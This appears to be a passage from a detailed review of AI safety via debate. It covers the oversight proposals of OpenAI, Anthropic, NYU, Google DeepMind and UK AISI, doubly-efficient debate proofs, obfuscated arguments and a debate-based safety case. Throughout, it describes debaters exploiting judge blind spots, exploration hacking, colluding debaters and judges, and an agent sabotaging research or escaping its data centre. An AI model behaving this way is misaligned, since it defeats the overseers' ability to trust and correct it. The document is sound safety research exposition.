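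A more general objection is that dividing alignment into outer and inner problems is a mistake. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that people did not acquire their values by learning to pursue a reliable standard of evaluation, and that developers who insist on training AI that way would give up the only process known to have produced minds with human-compatible values. If this is right, debate aims at something harder than alignment requires. But the argument shows at most that another method exists, and developers would still need to know how to use it on a machine.

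Buhl and colleagues adopted the same division in 2025. In their summary, debate solves outer alignment when combined with exploration guarantees, a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input. Outer alignment and continued training then solve inner alignment well enough in low-stakes settings. A critic could point out that these additions are the hard part, and they would agree, since they proposed a research agenda to fill the gaps.

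A long list of gaps would not be enough to show that the premises are as hard as the original problem. The critics' case would be stronger if every attempted repair turned out to need a general method for reading or controlling what a model wants. The search for a way around obfuscated arguments had already produced one example, since Barnes thought that completing imitative generalization would be close to solving interpretability. Evidence that increasingly capable debaters did not use working exploits, even when they had good reason to think nobody would notice, would support debate, though a guarantee about training that holds whatever the model wants would support it more.

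### Testing the premises separately

The best general reply to both charges is that dividing a problem can help even when every part remains unsolved. If a premise fails, researchers can find out which one and then stop or change the design, but only if they can test the premises before relying on a powerful system. The approach also depends on every premise being true. If five independent premises each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about a third.

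Wentworth cited one such test in a criticism of problem factorization, the family of methods that divide hard questions into easier ones. Wentworth labelled the criticism an uncharitable rant, not a considered judgment. In the test, the research organization Ought gave groups programming and mathematics puzzles to solve in relay. Each person had about five minutes with a puzzle, wrote notes in a shared document, and passed the puzzle on.

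A participant told Wentworth that people spent most of their time trying to catch up and often repeated one another's work. Eventually somebody, usually the same person, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in five minutes. Wentworth thought anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted this.

Wentworth also drew evidence from business. A business owner who knows no law and a lawyer who does not know exactly what the owner wants usually write a worse contract together than an owner with legal training would write alone. For centuries people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem, but they have not found a general solution.

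Given Shah's distinction between debate and amplification, Ought's relay experiment is fairly direct evidence against amplification with human participants but much weaker evidence against debate. Its participants had to find a good division of the work themselves, a task that debate leaves to the AI systems. Wentworth objected briefly to debate itself, comparing it to an extremely long jury trial and observing that juries are not known for their reliability.

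Shah also doubted that companies were a good guide, because copies of one model would have less office politics than a group of different people and could get used to a shared way of working. Shah pictured a team of Shahs doing much better than one. Wentworth agreed that a small team of Wentworths would too, but thought they would manage mainly by not using very many copies. Experiments with larger teams could address this disagreement about how far the benefit extends.

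Wentworth heard about Ought's experiment in 2019, expected it to fail, and considered factorization the best kind of bad idea, one that experiments would soon correct. By 2022 Wentworth's complaint was that new researchers were taking up the idea faster than experiments could discourage them. Wentworth was criticizing how researchers respond to evidence, while accepting that the premise can be tested.

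### Does the presentation hide the difficulty?

Even premises that researchers can test do little good if the researchers look elsewhere. The complaint about presentation would go like this:

1. The best-known result about debate assumes a judge who never errs and debaters with unlimited computing power.
2. The serious doubts are about how far real judges and trained debaters fall short of this.
3. Readers who see the theorem first may treat its reach as a measure of how promising debate is.
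4. Researchers then work on extending the theorem and refining the rules, while the doubtful premises get less attention.

Demski tentatively made part of this complaint. Everyone else seemed to accept that there were good arguments for several claims about debate, but Demski was "kind of worried that there aren't really arguments for those things". Demski thought the PSPACE result revealed little about fallible judges. Suppose an AI adviser helps someone plan the shortest route through a set of cities, and the person approves any route the adviser calls "peaceful" or "democratic" without checking its length. Further rounds of debate might correct that error, but debate would then use up its power correcting the judge's mistakes instead of solving harder problems.

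Shah asked whether anyone really thought the theorem proved something about the safety of debate in messy cases, when its purpose was to give an intuition for how much debate could extend a person's abilities. Demski allowed that the mistake might have been to assume that proponents meant more than that. But careful readers did treat such theorems as evidence. Hubinger took the extension to NEXP as a strong theoretical argument that debate could produce highly capable systems, but added that the practical benefit might be minimal because no real model can be arbitrarily strong. Barnes and Christiano gave up most of that benefit seven months later.

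Steiner wrote that when people notice that a training objective rewards deception, they are tempted to keep the objective and treat preventing deception as a separate problem. Research on that problem may be useful, but it doesn't fix the objective. Wentworth suspected that newer schemes grew more complicated until they no longer resembled any institution known to fail, which let their supporters say that nobody knew whether they would work. Wentworth added that this was probably too harsh.

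Soares was more concerned about where the field's effort went than about how anyone described a plan. Soares feared a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while its good behaviour does not, and forecast "death by problem not assailed" because almost nobody seemed to be working on it. Soares warned that the essay's dialogues were with imaginary versions of the researchers and might misrepresent them. Of debate's premises, the one closest to Soares's concern is about behaviour after deployment, which the 2018 paper had openly left to other methods.

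It is hard to argue that the 2018 paper concealed its problems, since it listed ten reasons to worry alongside its theorem. Yudkowsky, a demanding critic, wrote that year that a researcher's ideas could reasonably solve some problems and create others, as long as the large unsolved areas were clearly marked. By that standard, the paper did well on the problems with the judge and the instability of training, both of which were prominent in its list.

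The paper handled obfuscated arguments less well. It mentioned the problem only when discussing a safeguard and did not include it among the ten worries, so readers would not have guessed how much depended on it.

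## 2022–early 2025: what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind said remained unproven

OpenAI stopped its experiments with human debaters because of obfuscated arguments, and afterwards gave debate only a small part in its plans. In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu named debate as one of three techniques they wanted to use, but their main direction was recursive reward modeling, in which AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems. Most of the new work on debate came from Anthropic, New York University (NYU) and Google DeepMind.

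### OpenAI: is evaluating easier than generating?

Leike, Schulman and Wu knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought finding one would probably be very difficult. They proposed building an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, with people reviewing its work. The plan assumes that evaluating alignment research, especially with help from AI, is much easier than producing it.

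Later in 2022, Leike defended this premise in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* and wrote that it also underlies debate "to some extent". Most of his evidence came from other fields. Buyers, for example, can compare smartphones they could never build. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12, yet two committees reviewing the same papers agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. The conference accepts about a quarter of submissions, so two committees that chose at random would agree about 62% of the time, which makes the 77% figure less impressive.

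Debate relies on a different comparison, between how hard it is to tell a lie and how hard it is to refute one. One of Leike's own exceptions shows that the two comparisons can give different results. It is easy to encrypt a photograph of a dog, but very hard to tell whether some data is an encrypted photograph of a dog. In a debate, an honest debater who had encrypted the photograph could settle the dispute easily by giving the judge the key, even though the data is hard to evaluate without it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) connected the two premises by noting that when people cannot tell whether a critique is correct, a critique of the critique may help.

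Evaluation may also be easy for ordinary work but hard for work designed to mislead. Leike described how an AI system could plant a hidden weakness in another model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers are afraid to run a suspicious program, writing a new one may be easier than finding the flaw. Debate is meant for such adversarial cases, so evidence about smartphones and honest conference papers gives it little support.

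Leike's answer to obfuscated arguments was to throw out any work that an AI system cannot justify, even if its intuition happens to be right. People might then have to use a slower program, but Leike thought this acceptable for a system that only did alignment research. The rule helps less against an obfuscated argument, which offers evidence for every step, than against a model that offers no evidence.

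OpenAI listed five limitations of its approach. It was investing too little in robustness and interpretability. AI assistants might amplify subtle biases in the evaluation. Lessons from current models might not apply to much more capable ones, and the hardest part of alignment might be unrelated to the training signal. The least capable model that could help with alignment research might also be too dangerous to use unless it was already aligned. OpenAI conceded that if this was true, AI systems would not be much help in solving alignment. Yudkowsky had made a similar objection to amplification in 2018.

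In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the work a fifth of the computing power it had secured. Its first goal was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. OpenAI planned to train it with scalable oversight, check its behaviour and internal workings, and test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them. The announcement does not mention debate. In a footnote, OpenAI warned that two assumptions could fail: that models generalize well after deployment, and that they cannot detect and undermine supervision during training. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024.

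### Anthropic and NYU: a judge who may decline to decide

Sam Bowman and Tamera Lanham drafted a debate agenda for Anthropic and NYU in early 2023, which Ansh Radhakrishnan described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Each debater argues for an assigned answer to a two-answer question, whereas in 2018 the debaters chose their own answers. The judge reads the whole debate instead of following one disputed branch, and trains alongside the debaters on questions whose answers the experimenters know. If neither side makes a complete case, the judge may leave the debate undecided.

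The aim was to let a weaker judge learn anything that a stronger debater could "fully justify to the judge". This was narrower than the 2018 aim, which included settling questions whose full argument is too large to write out. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman said that theoretical problems stood in the way of that earlier goal, and that researchers would have to return to it if such questions turned out to be central to safety.

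Bowman named three things that had to hold even for the smaller aim:

- Judges who learn on questions with known answers must also judge well in harder and less familiar subjects. Bowman called this a big open question.
- The simplest argument for the right answer must be simple enough for some human judge to follow.
- Judges must have no blind spots that training cannot remove.

An audience member objected to the third point, saying that if people have blind spots, the equilibrium of the game may be the strategy that exploits them best. Bowman replied that a careful judge who kept falling for the same fallacy would probably learn to recognize it, and that if people could not learn this, science and democracy would be in trouble too. But judges can learn from their mistakes only when someone points them out, so this kind of training will not reveal a blind spot that affects only questions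 whose answers nobody knows.

Another questioner asked what would happen if both debaters were confidently wrong because they lacked the right theory. Bowman answered that the judge must check all the evidence and logic, and should not side with a debater just for arguing better. A successful case would often be close to a proof, so debates might be very long and expensive. The Anthropic and NYU version depends more on the judge and less on the opponent than the 2018 game, in which the judge could accept Bob's claim about expedited passports because Alice did not contest it.

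The option of leaving a debate undecided was meant to limit the damage from obfuscated arguments. It also gives a debater who expects to lose a reason to confuse the judge until both answers seem equally likely, because the debaters' reward depends on the judge's confidence. Radhakrishnan acknowledged that the option makes the honest debater's job harder, but thought this tolerable because the honest debater has a built-in advantage, which is "sort of a foundational assumption of Debate". The safeguard therefore depends on an assumption that obfuscated arguments had put in doubt.

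Radhakrishnan's first training runs could not test that premise, because each debater wrote a single statement without seeing the other's. They did reveal a weakness in the judge, which the debater learned to exploit by introducing false answers with a warning that the other answer might look right at first glance. This stopped once the experimenters trained the judge too, but Radhakrishnan expected debaters to find other tricks. Radhakrishnan left it to later experiments to test whether debate would work with models that were already scheming against their developers.

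### Doubly-efficient debate

In November 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the structured game but dropped the assumption that the honest debater could take an exponential number of steps. Under their rules, the honest debater can win in a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The game is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater does little more work than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge does far less.

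The paper also represents human judgement in a new way, as an oracle. In complexity theory, an oracle is a black box that answers any question in one step. Here, the oracle might answer whether a clause in a contract is ambiguous, giving the yes or no that a person would give. The problem to be solved is a procedure, *M*, which may be written in ordinary language and may consult the oracle many times.

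The 2018 theorem treated the judge as an algorithm with known code, but nobody has the code for human judgement. Complexity theorists have well-known methods that let a weak checker verify the work of a single, much more powerful prover. These methods use the mathematical details of the computation, so they can fail when the computation consults a black box such as a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that efficient checking is possible in this case if two provers compete.

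When a debater consults the oracle, it is predicting what a person would say. When the judge consults it, a real person answers. Only the judge's questions take up human time. If people always gave the same answer to the same question, the game would be very simple:

1. Alice writes out every step of *M*, including her predictions of human answers.
2. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

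Suppose checking a contract takes 100,000 steps. If the contract is sound, Alice carries out the steps correctly and Bob has no error to point to. If it is unsound and Alice says otherwise, at least one of her steps must be false. Bob carries out the same 100,000 steps, compares his results with hers, and points to the first difference. Alice gains nothing by spending far longer than Bob preparing her lie, because it still has to fit into 100,000 steps that Bob can check. For a computation of *T* steps, each honest debater needs time at most proportional to *T* log *T*.

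Obfuscated arguments cannot arise here, because the theorem excludes arguments that are too long for Bob to check in full. It also covers problems for which Alice must first propose a solution or a plan, provided she can write out a justification that people could verify. These problems correspond to NP and MA with human judgement added, roughly the level Barnes and Christiano had fallen back to in 2020. The theorem improved on that position by removing the need for a person to read the whole justification.

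### Random answers and the Lipschitz condition

In reality people disagree, so each human answer has a probability. This brings back the problem the 2018 paper left open, in which Alice reports 100 heads in 100 coin tosses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues solved it by ensuring that neither debater could choose the random outcomes.

Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions require the debaters to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, which is a matter of judgement. For each step, the game works as follows:

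1. Alice states a probability. For example, she says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a certain study.
2. A fresh copy of Alice and a fresh copy of Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and drop anything before the decimal point, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the result is no greater than Alice's probability, the answer for this step is yes. Here 0.3 is less than 0.75, so the study counts as flawed.
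4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it and claims that Alice's probability is wrong.
5. If Bob stops the debate, the judge puts the question to many people. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, and Bob wins if it is not.

If Bob never objects, the answer at the last step decides the debate. As long as one debater picks numbers at random, the combined number is random, so the other cannot control it. In the coin example, Alice can no longer report heads every time. She can either state the true probability of 50% and accept the result of the draw, or state a false probability that Bob can expose.

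A difficulty remains, because the judge can only estimate a probability from a sample. Alice can therefore get away with a small error at every step, and over a long computation small errors might add up to a wrong answer. The theorem limits this danger with a Lipschitz condition. Let *O* be the oracle that represents real human judgement, and *O*′ any other oracle. The procedure *M* is *K*-Lipschitz at *O* if, for every input *x*,

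|P[*M* with *O* answers yes on *x*] − P[*M* with *O*′ answers yes on *x*]| < *K* · *D*,

where *D* is the largest difference between the two oracles' probabilities of answering yes to any one question. If *K* is 5 and no human answer becomes more than one percentage point more or less likely, the probability of a final yes changes by less than five points. The stability condition in later versions of debate has a similar purpose.

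The judge's effort grows with the square of *K*, because an estimate that is twice as precise takes four times as many answers. Consider a contract with 1,000 clauses, where people approve or reject each clause. How much *K* matters depends on how the clauses determine the verdict:

| Rule for accepting the contract | People's opinion of each clause | *K* | *K*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clause, chosen at random, passes | Any | About 1 | About 1 |
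| More than half of the clauses pass | Evenly divided | About 25 | About 640 |
| Every clause passes | Everyone approves | About 1,000 | About 1,000,000 |

Under the last rule, if each clause's chance of approval falls from 100% to 99.9%, the contract's chance of passing falls from 100% to 37%. The judge would have to estimate Alice's probabilities so precisely that debate would take far more human answers than the 1,000 needed to review the whole contract. In general, the theorem saves human effort only when *K* grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

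This is awkward, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced their work with the example of laws and contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. The designer can sometimes reduce *K* by adding redundancy. If *M* uses the majority view of three people on each clause, *K* falls from about 1,000 to about 35. *K*² is then about 1,200, compared with the 3,000 answers needed to carry out the procedure in full. This works only when most people agree about each clause.

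These comparisons leave out the proof's very large constants. Even when *K* is 1, the judge in the protocol as written needs about 20 million human answers after an objection. The constants serve the proof and don't estimate what a practical debate would need, but they show that a "constant" amount of human judgement can still be very large.

Each debate gives the right result with a probability of at least 60%. At 60%, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The remaining doubts are therefore about whether the proof's assumptions fit real debates.

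### What the theorem still assumes

The theorem's most important assumption is that the computation consists of steps that people can check and that both debaters can carry out in full. The theorem doesn't cover a physicist's trained intuition unless someone can turn it into such steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues called this assumption a key requirement and limitation, and asked whether some intermediate model could cover longer computations without bringing back obfuscated arguments.

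The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately. The paper said this might overestimate AI systems' abilities, and asked whether approximate predictions would be enough.

Debate also assumes that human judgement is right when people have unlimited time. Irving said in 2025 that such models assume that running the lengthy procedure in full would give a safe answer, and that debate only provides a way to skip steps. The theorem allows random disagreement between people, but not errors that most of them share. If 90% of people would overlook a real flaw in a caffeine study, an honest Alice has to state a 10% chance that a person finds it, and the judge will confirm that she is right. Honesty in this game means predicting people's judgements correctly, whether or not those judgements are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate could tolerate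 an oracle that is wrong about some questions.

The theorem shows that the honest side can expect a higher reward than the liar, but not that training will find the honest strategy. The 2023 design also relies on the two models continuing to debate after training, without human judges, and people trust Alice's answer unless Bob objects. In the 2018 proposal, the trained system could answer without a debate. Keeping Bob adds a check, but it works only if he continues to object when he should.

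The theorem is evidence against the critics' charge of circularity. It holds whatever the dishonest debater wants and however powerful that debater is, so it does not assume aligned debaters. But its proof that honesty can win covers only questions where people could, in principle, have checked the whole answer themselves. On harder questions, debate depends much more on the premise about breaking an answer into steps.

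### When the full argument is too long

The DeepMind researchers examined that premise in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024). They hoped to give debate the kind of guarantee that cryptography gives secure computer systems, a proof that rests on a few clear assumptions and matches what happens in practice.

One defence of the premise is that human thought and AI are both forms of computation. If any kind of computer can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, people could in principle carry out any AI system's reasoning in polynomially more steps. But that can still be far too many steps. For example, a model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its enormous training data, and a version of that rule that people could check might be as long as the data itself.

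To study this case, the researchers added a second oracle for questions that an AI debater can answer directly but a person cannot. Suppose an answer takes 1,000 such steps, and each would take 1,000 human-checkable steps to justify, so the full argument has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes out only the first 1,000, Bob picks one to dispute, and Alice expands it into 1,000 more. Bob then picks one of these for the judge to check, so Alice writes out 2,000 steps instead of a million.

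Obfuscated arguments eliminate the large reduction in work that this seems to offer. Alice can fill her first 1,000 steps with questions that even the AI oracle cannot answer, such as whether RSA-2048 has a factor in a given range, and Bob may then have to go through them all.

The researchers explored a way for Bob to show that Alice is claiming knowledge she does not have. He secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, and asks a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. Bob knows the factors, but the copy does not. If it claims that there is no factor in a range that contains one, he can prove it wrong. They called such a question a trapdoor, after the hidden shortcuts used in cryptography. The method works only if Bob can make hard questions whose answers he knows and Alice cannot tell them from the questions in the real debate.

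Both conditions can fail. A cryptographic hash function turns any string into an output that nobody can feasibly reverse. If the problem is to find a string that produces a given output, Bob can easily make a trapdoor by picking a string first and computing its output. If the output is fixed and the problem is to find a string that produces it when combined with another given string, Bob cannot make even one solved example. The researchers did not know which kinds of question would suit the method.

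Readers raised the simpler objection that the copy of Alice could just say "I don't know". That answer would count against her original claim only if the two questions were known to be equally hard, and the researchers replied that they did not know how to state that condition usefully. They said they had found a different protocol with better properties and would publish it soon. They also wrote that even a successful protocol would not guarantee that a model trained by debate behaves exactly as its developers intended.

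### What DeepMind still needed in 2025

By April 2025, Google DeepMind had made debate the main focus of its research on amplified oversight, its term for using AI to help people supervise AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gave two reasons: debate had attractive theoretical properties, which allowed some research before superhuman AI existed, and language models had made experiments possible. DeepMind was less hopeful about weak-to-strong generalization, in which developers train a strong model on flawed human supervision and try to get it to generalize as they want. It also treated automated alignment research as a way to speed up the work, whereas OpenAI had made it the main goal.

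DeepMind's standard for amplified oversight was that a person's feedback on an AI system's output should be as good as if the person understood every reason behind the output and had unlimited time to think about the decision. These reasons include habits and rules of thumb that the system cannot put into words. For example, a model may recommend an action because of a statistical pattern in its training data that has no short description. DeepMind wrote that good oversight should take such reasons into account, but gave no way for a debate to do so. The doubly-efficient theorem covers only reasoning that debaters can write out in steps, so it does not meet this standard.

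DeepMind now called the central claim of 2018 a "key requirement" and said that whether it holds was a major focus of current research. It had partial theoretical results supporting the claim, but listed obfuscated arguments as an unsolved problem. It said debate will not achieve its purpose if an honest debater cannot efficiently answer arguments made in bad faith.

DeepMind also made the assumption about the judge more explicit. Debate reduces a hard question to easier ones, which people are assumed to judge correctly. But people may be systematically biased even about fairly simple questions. Raters may prefer longer answers, for instance, particularly when they are tired or cannot follow the content. DeepMind suggested avoiding questions on which people are badly biased, or modelling the bias and correcting for it. To make that correction, developers would have to know which judgements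 are mistaken, which is the problem debate was supposed to solve for questions that nobody can check.

The plan assumes that AI abilities will not make large, sudden jumps as developers gradually increase computing power and research effort. DeepMind therefore expected to be able to test its methods on each new generation of models and find false assumptions before they became dangerous. This supports the proponents' claim, made in reply to critics, that they can test the premises of debate separately and in advance. There may still be little time for the tests, because DeepMind also thought that AI might soon accelerate its own development.

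Even with perfect feedback, a model may learn an unintended goal that fits the training signal. DeepMind left this problem to other methods, such as searching for inputs that make the model fail and continuing to train it after deployment. It planned to use cheaper AI judges to supervise far more behaviour than people could, but recognized that a misaligned judge might deliberately overlook another model's bad actions. DeepMind proposed inserting known examples of bad behaviour into the judge's work to see whether it reported them, which would work only if the judge could not tell the planted examples from real ones.

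## May 2025: the UK AI Security Institute's safety case and its missing evidence

In May 2025, a month after Google DeepMind set out what it still needed from debate, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) worked out what a company would have to show before relying on debate in one deployment. Their safety case is the fullest statement of what debate assumes, largely because the format leaves little room for implicit premises. Anyone writing one must break each claim into smaller claims or support it with evidence, and must also list its "defeaters", facts that, if true, would undermine it. The 2018 paper named ten worries but did not show which step of the argument each one threatened.

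The sketch concerns an AI system that no company had built, and for much of the evidence it only describes what someone might one day supply. Its intended conclusion is that the system will not, on its own initiative, do something extremely harmful, even though it could. Earlier safety case sketches for AI had mostly argued that a system was too weak to cause such harm, or that outside safeguards would contain it. According to Buhl and colleagues, theirs was the first detailed sketch to argue that the system itself is aligned, and the first to rely mainly on theory about training instead of test results.

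### A research agent in a sealed data centre

The imagined system is a language model that does AI research inside an AI company. It runs in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person a week or two to answer. It can use the computers freely for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They don't ask it questions that depend on value judgements.

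A second copy of the model, called the oracle, advises developers in conversation but can't run code. It might persuade or blackmail them, and the two copies might conspire. Buhl and colleagues left these dangers to separate arguments and focused on the agent, which might sabotage research by faking data or hiding a bug in its code. They assumed the agent is better than people at research, but not extremely superhuman.

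Debate trains the agent to be honest, which in the sketch means giving correct answers. The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. While the system is in use, its error rate does not drift above a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

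| Claim | What has to be true | Evidence in the sketch | State of the evidence in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debaters with realistic computing power can reach equilibrium | A proof about the debate game | Still to come |
| 1 | Training can find that equilibrium | A theorem about much simpler games | Proved, but not for debate |
| 1 | Exploration hacking is the main obstacle | None | Blank |
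| 1 | The debaters are not exploration hacking | Exploration guarantees | No known method |
| 2 | Debate gives nearly the same answers as a much longer procedure, *M* | A proof about the debate game | Still to come |
| 2 | *M* is a sound way to find the truth | Theoretical arguments | Argued, with known weaknesses |
| 2 | Human judgements, and the model's imitation of them, are accurate enough | Trial debates and tests of the judge model | Mostly missing |
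| 2 | Small errors do not change *M*'s answers | None | Blank |
| 3 | Continued training stops the error rate from drifting | A description of the training | Argued |
| 4 | Sabotage takes many bad actions | Analysis of possible attacks | Argued |
| 4 | The agent cannot take that many | A calculation | Simple, if errors are not coordinated |

### Has training found the best play?

A company could observe that further training no longer improves the debaters much, but it would then have to show that they have stopped at an equilibrium and not somewhere worse. The only theorem Buhl and colleagues cite here is that computers can quickly find equilibria in certain games where one player moves first and the other responds. In those games a table can list every option, which is impossible for debate in ordinary language. Buhl and colleagues also warn that turning a model's rules of thumb into explicit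 arguments might take very large trees of claims, which would make the equilibrium slow to reach.

Buhl and colleagues thought exploration hacking was the most likely reason for training to stop in the wrong place, but called this "mostly a hunch". When a debater holds back a strong counterargument, its rewards may level off much as they would at equilibrium. Gradient descent might also get stuck by accident. A very capable model might manipulate how training changes it, but Buhl and colleagues assumed their system could not.

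To rule out exploration hacking, the company needs an exploration guarantee. One proposed test is to freeze Alice and continue training Bob against her. At equilibrium Bob cannot gain from more training, so if Alice's reward does not fall, she was probably not holding back. But the test depends on Bob being willing to explore, and he may have the same reasons to hold back. Another proposal is to have a trusted model produce many answers and keep the best, which gives a lower limit on how much the debater should be able to improve by exploring. Other proposals are to examine the model's internal structure, and Buhl and colleagues strongly expected new methods of this kind to be necessary. They called the lack of a robust guarantee "a major gap".

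In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed that models deliberately trained to resist reinforcement learning can do so. They found that simple forms of this behaviour are detectable, and named safety cases based on debate among the arguments it could undermine.

Buhl and colleagues saw an advantage in this framing because nobody has a precise definition of scheming, while "giving up reward" has a fairly clear meaning in a game with a score. The same guarantee would cover collusion between the debaters. If Bob helps Alice by staying silent about a flaw in her argument, he gives up reward he could have won by mentioning it.

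A commenter on the forum version by Buhl and colleagues objected that this moves most of the alignment problem into the guarantee. Suppose a model knows a password that people could check but would never guess. Training cannot find the password by chance, so a complete solution to exploration hacking would have to make the model reveal it. Such a solution would amount to aligning the model to the goal of telling people everything they can verify, which the commenter did not think was clearly easier than alignment as a whole.

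This is the most specific form of the objection that debate's premises are as hard to establish as alignment itself, and it is convincing against a worst-case guarantee. But the sketch only has to show that the model is not giving up *substantial* reward, so a few well-kept secrets are acceptable if the deployment can tolerate a few errors. The commenter also thought that handling some cases of exploration hacking, up to some level of capability, was very doable. Still, the expected need for new ways to examine models' internals supports the critics, because it makes debate depend on progress in another unsolved field.

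The same commenter also argued that debaters will probably always get a little better with more training, so a company may never see a clear point at which to stop. It would need to know how close to the best possible play is close enough.

### The computation *M*

The second claim is that good play produces mostly correct answers. Nobody can check this directly, because debate is meant for answers that people cannot check. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary procedure, *M*, that covers every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge settle every line of dispute. If each claim splits into ten subclaims six times over, the judge in *M* settles a million claims at the bottom level, while a recursive debate follows one path and needs only one of them judged.

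The argument then has two steps. The first is that debate at equilibrium gives the same answers as a slightly altered version of *M*, and the second is that slightly altered versions of *M* mostly give true answers. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat to the first step, because *M* would find the hidden flaw and the debaters would not. Buhl and colleagues hoped that prover-estimator debate, which they had not yet published, would solve this problem.

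The second step would be doubtful even if debate reproduced *M* perfectly. Some truths may have no step-by-step argument, which would limit what debate can do. It would be worse if some falsehoods had convincing arguments. A shift in meaning like the one in OpenAI's iceberg debate could fool *M*, because its judges see only the claims at the bottom and may never compare how different branches use a word. Prover-estimator debate does not include cross-examination, OpenAI's remedy for such shifts.

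*M* also depends on its judges. Buhl and colleagues distinguish systematic human errors about reality from systematic errors in the model that imitates those humans. Trial debates could provide evidence about the human errors, but the problem raised in 2019 remains. Good results on questions with known answers may not carry over to other questions, and checks for known biases would miss those that nobody has noticed. Nobody knows how much systematic error is acceptable. The judge model might also misrepresent human opinion on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. A company could try to show that the judge is incapable of this, but that gets harder as judges become more capable. Buhl and colleagues expected good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

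One reader asked why anyone needs debate if human input is assumed to be good. An author replied that people can often evaluate a flaw they would not have found themselves, and that judging one subclaim is easier than judging a whole debate. This is a fair answer to the charge of circularity, because the sketch assumes good judgement about small questions and tries to derive correct answers to large ones. The reply still leaves open whether a million sound small judgements add up to a true conclusion, and nobody can test this by running *M* on a hard question.

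Another reader worried that AI systems would ask people questions unlike any they had considered before, and that judges who were reliable on familiar questions would become confused or easy to manipulate. An author replied that physicists knew roughly where Newton's theory had been tested, and saw it begin to fail, long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Similarly, debaters might be able to convince a judge that a question lies beyond the theories people understand, even if they could not teach the judge a better one. The system would then decline to answer. The author acknowledged that this limits what the system can do, and that the limit could be fatal in competition with less careful AI systems.

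In a research agenda published the same month, UK AISI's alignment team proposed a more formal version of this idea. The team would assume that people are wrong about some unknown small share of questions, and look for rules under which a debate ends in uncertainty whenever errors on that share could reverse the answer. A commenter on the agenda asked which human errors would not count as systematic in a detailed enough model, and thought that the notion of systematic error could expand to cover the whole alignment problem. A member of the team replied that the proposal still makes a big assumption about people, but a weaker one than before.

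The last requirement for *M* is stability, because training reaches equilibrium only approximately and the probabilities in a real debate will differ slightly from those in *M*. Buhl and colleagues did not yet know how to argue for stability and left the evidence box empty. The gap affects usefulness more than safety, because prover-estimator debate is supposed to give no answer to an unstable question, and the agent will have little to report if most research questions are unstable.

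### Training that never stops

Under the third claim, developers keep training the system while it is in use, to deal with new situations and with models that only pretended to be aligned. They use debates to evaluate every answer and action, and update the model at regular intervals using the same rewards as before. A model that behaves well only under training pressure therefore remains under that pressure.

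The idea comes from Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021). When the situations change, a model may do badly for a while, but it adapts as training continues. If no single decision matters much, the total cost of adapting is small. Let *ρ* be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the delay before retraining, and *T* the number of decisions. With perfect rewards, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than

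*ρk*√*T*.

Debate's rewards are not perfect, so Buhl and colleagues add a term for the errors that remain after training:

*ρk*√*T* + *ρ*ε′*T*.

Dividing by *T* gives an average loss per decision of *ρk*/√*T* + *ρ*ε′. If *k* is 10, ε′ is 0.1%, and we ignore constant factors, the first term falls from 0.1*ρ* after 10,000 decisions to 0.01*ρ* after a million, while the second stays at 0.001*ρ*. Continued training removes the loss from adapting to new situations but not the loss from errors that debate fails to catch. If one decision can be catastrophic, *ρ* is so large that the formula is not reassuring.

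### How many bad actions does sabotage take?

The fourth claim is about the errors that remain. Buhl and colleagues treat each one as the worst action a hostile agent could take, and argue that the agent would still need many of them to do serious damage. They say it could do this damage by sabotaging research, hiding malicious code in its output, or escaping from the data centre, but they work out the argument only for sabotaging research. In that case, the agent has to get a false paper past a separately trained checker, which debates the paper several times and rejects it unless it passes every time.

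The sketch contains no numbers, but an invented example shows how the calculation works. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, 0.1% of its actions are bad, and undetected sabotage takes 30 bad actions. An average run contains 10. If the errors are independent, the agent will almost never reach 30, but the result changes sharply under other conditions:

| Condition | Chance of sabotage |
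|---|---|
| Errors are independent, and each run is separate | About 1 in 4 million per run |
| A single bad action is enough | Over 99.99% per run |
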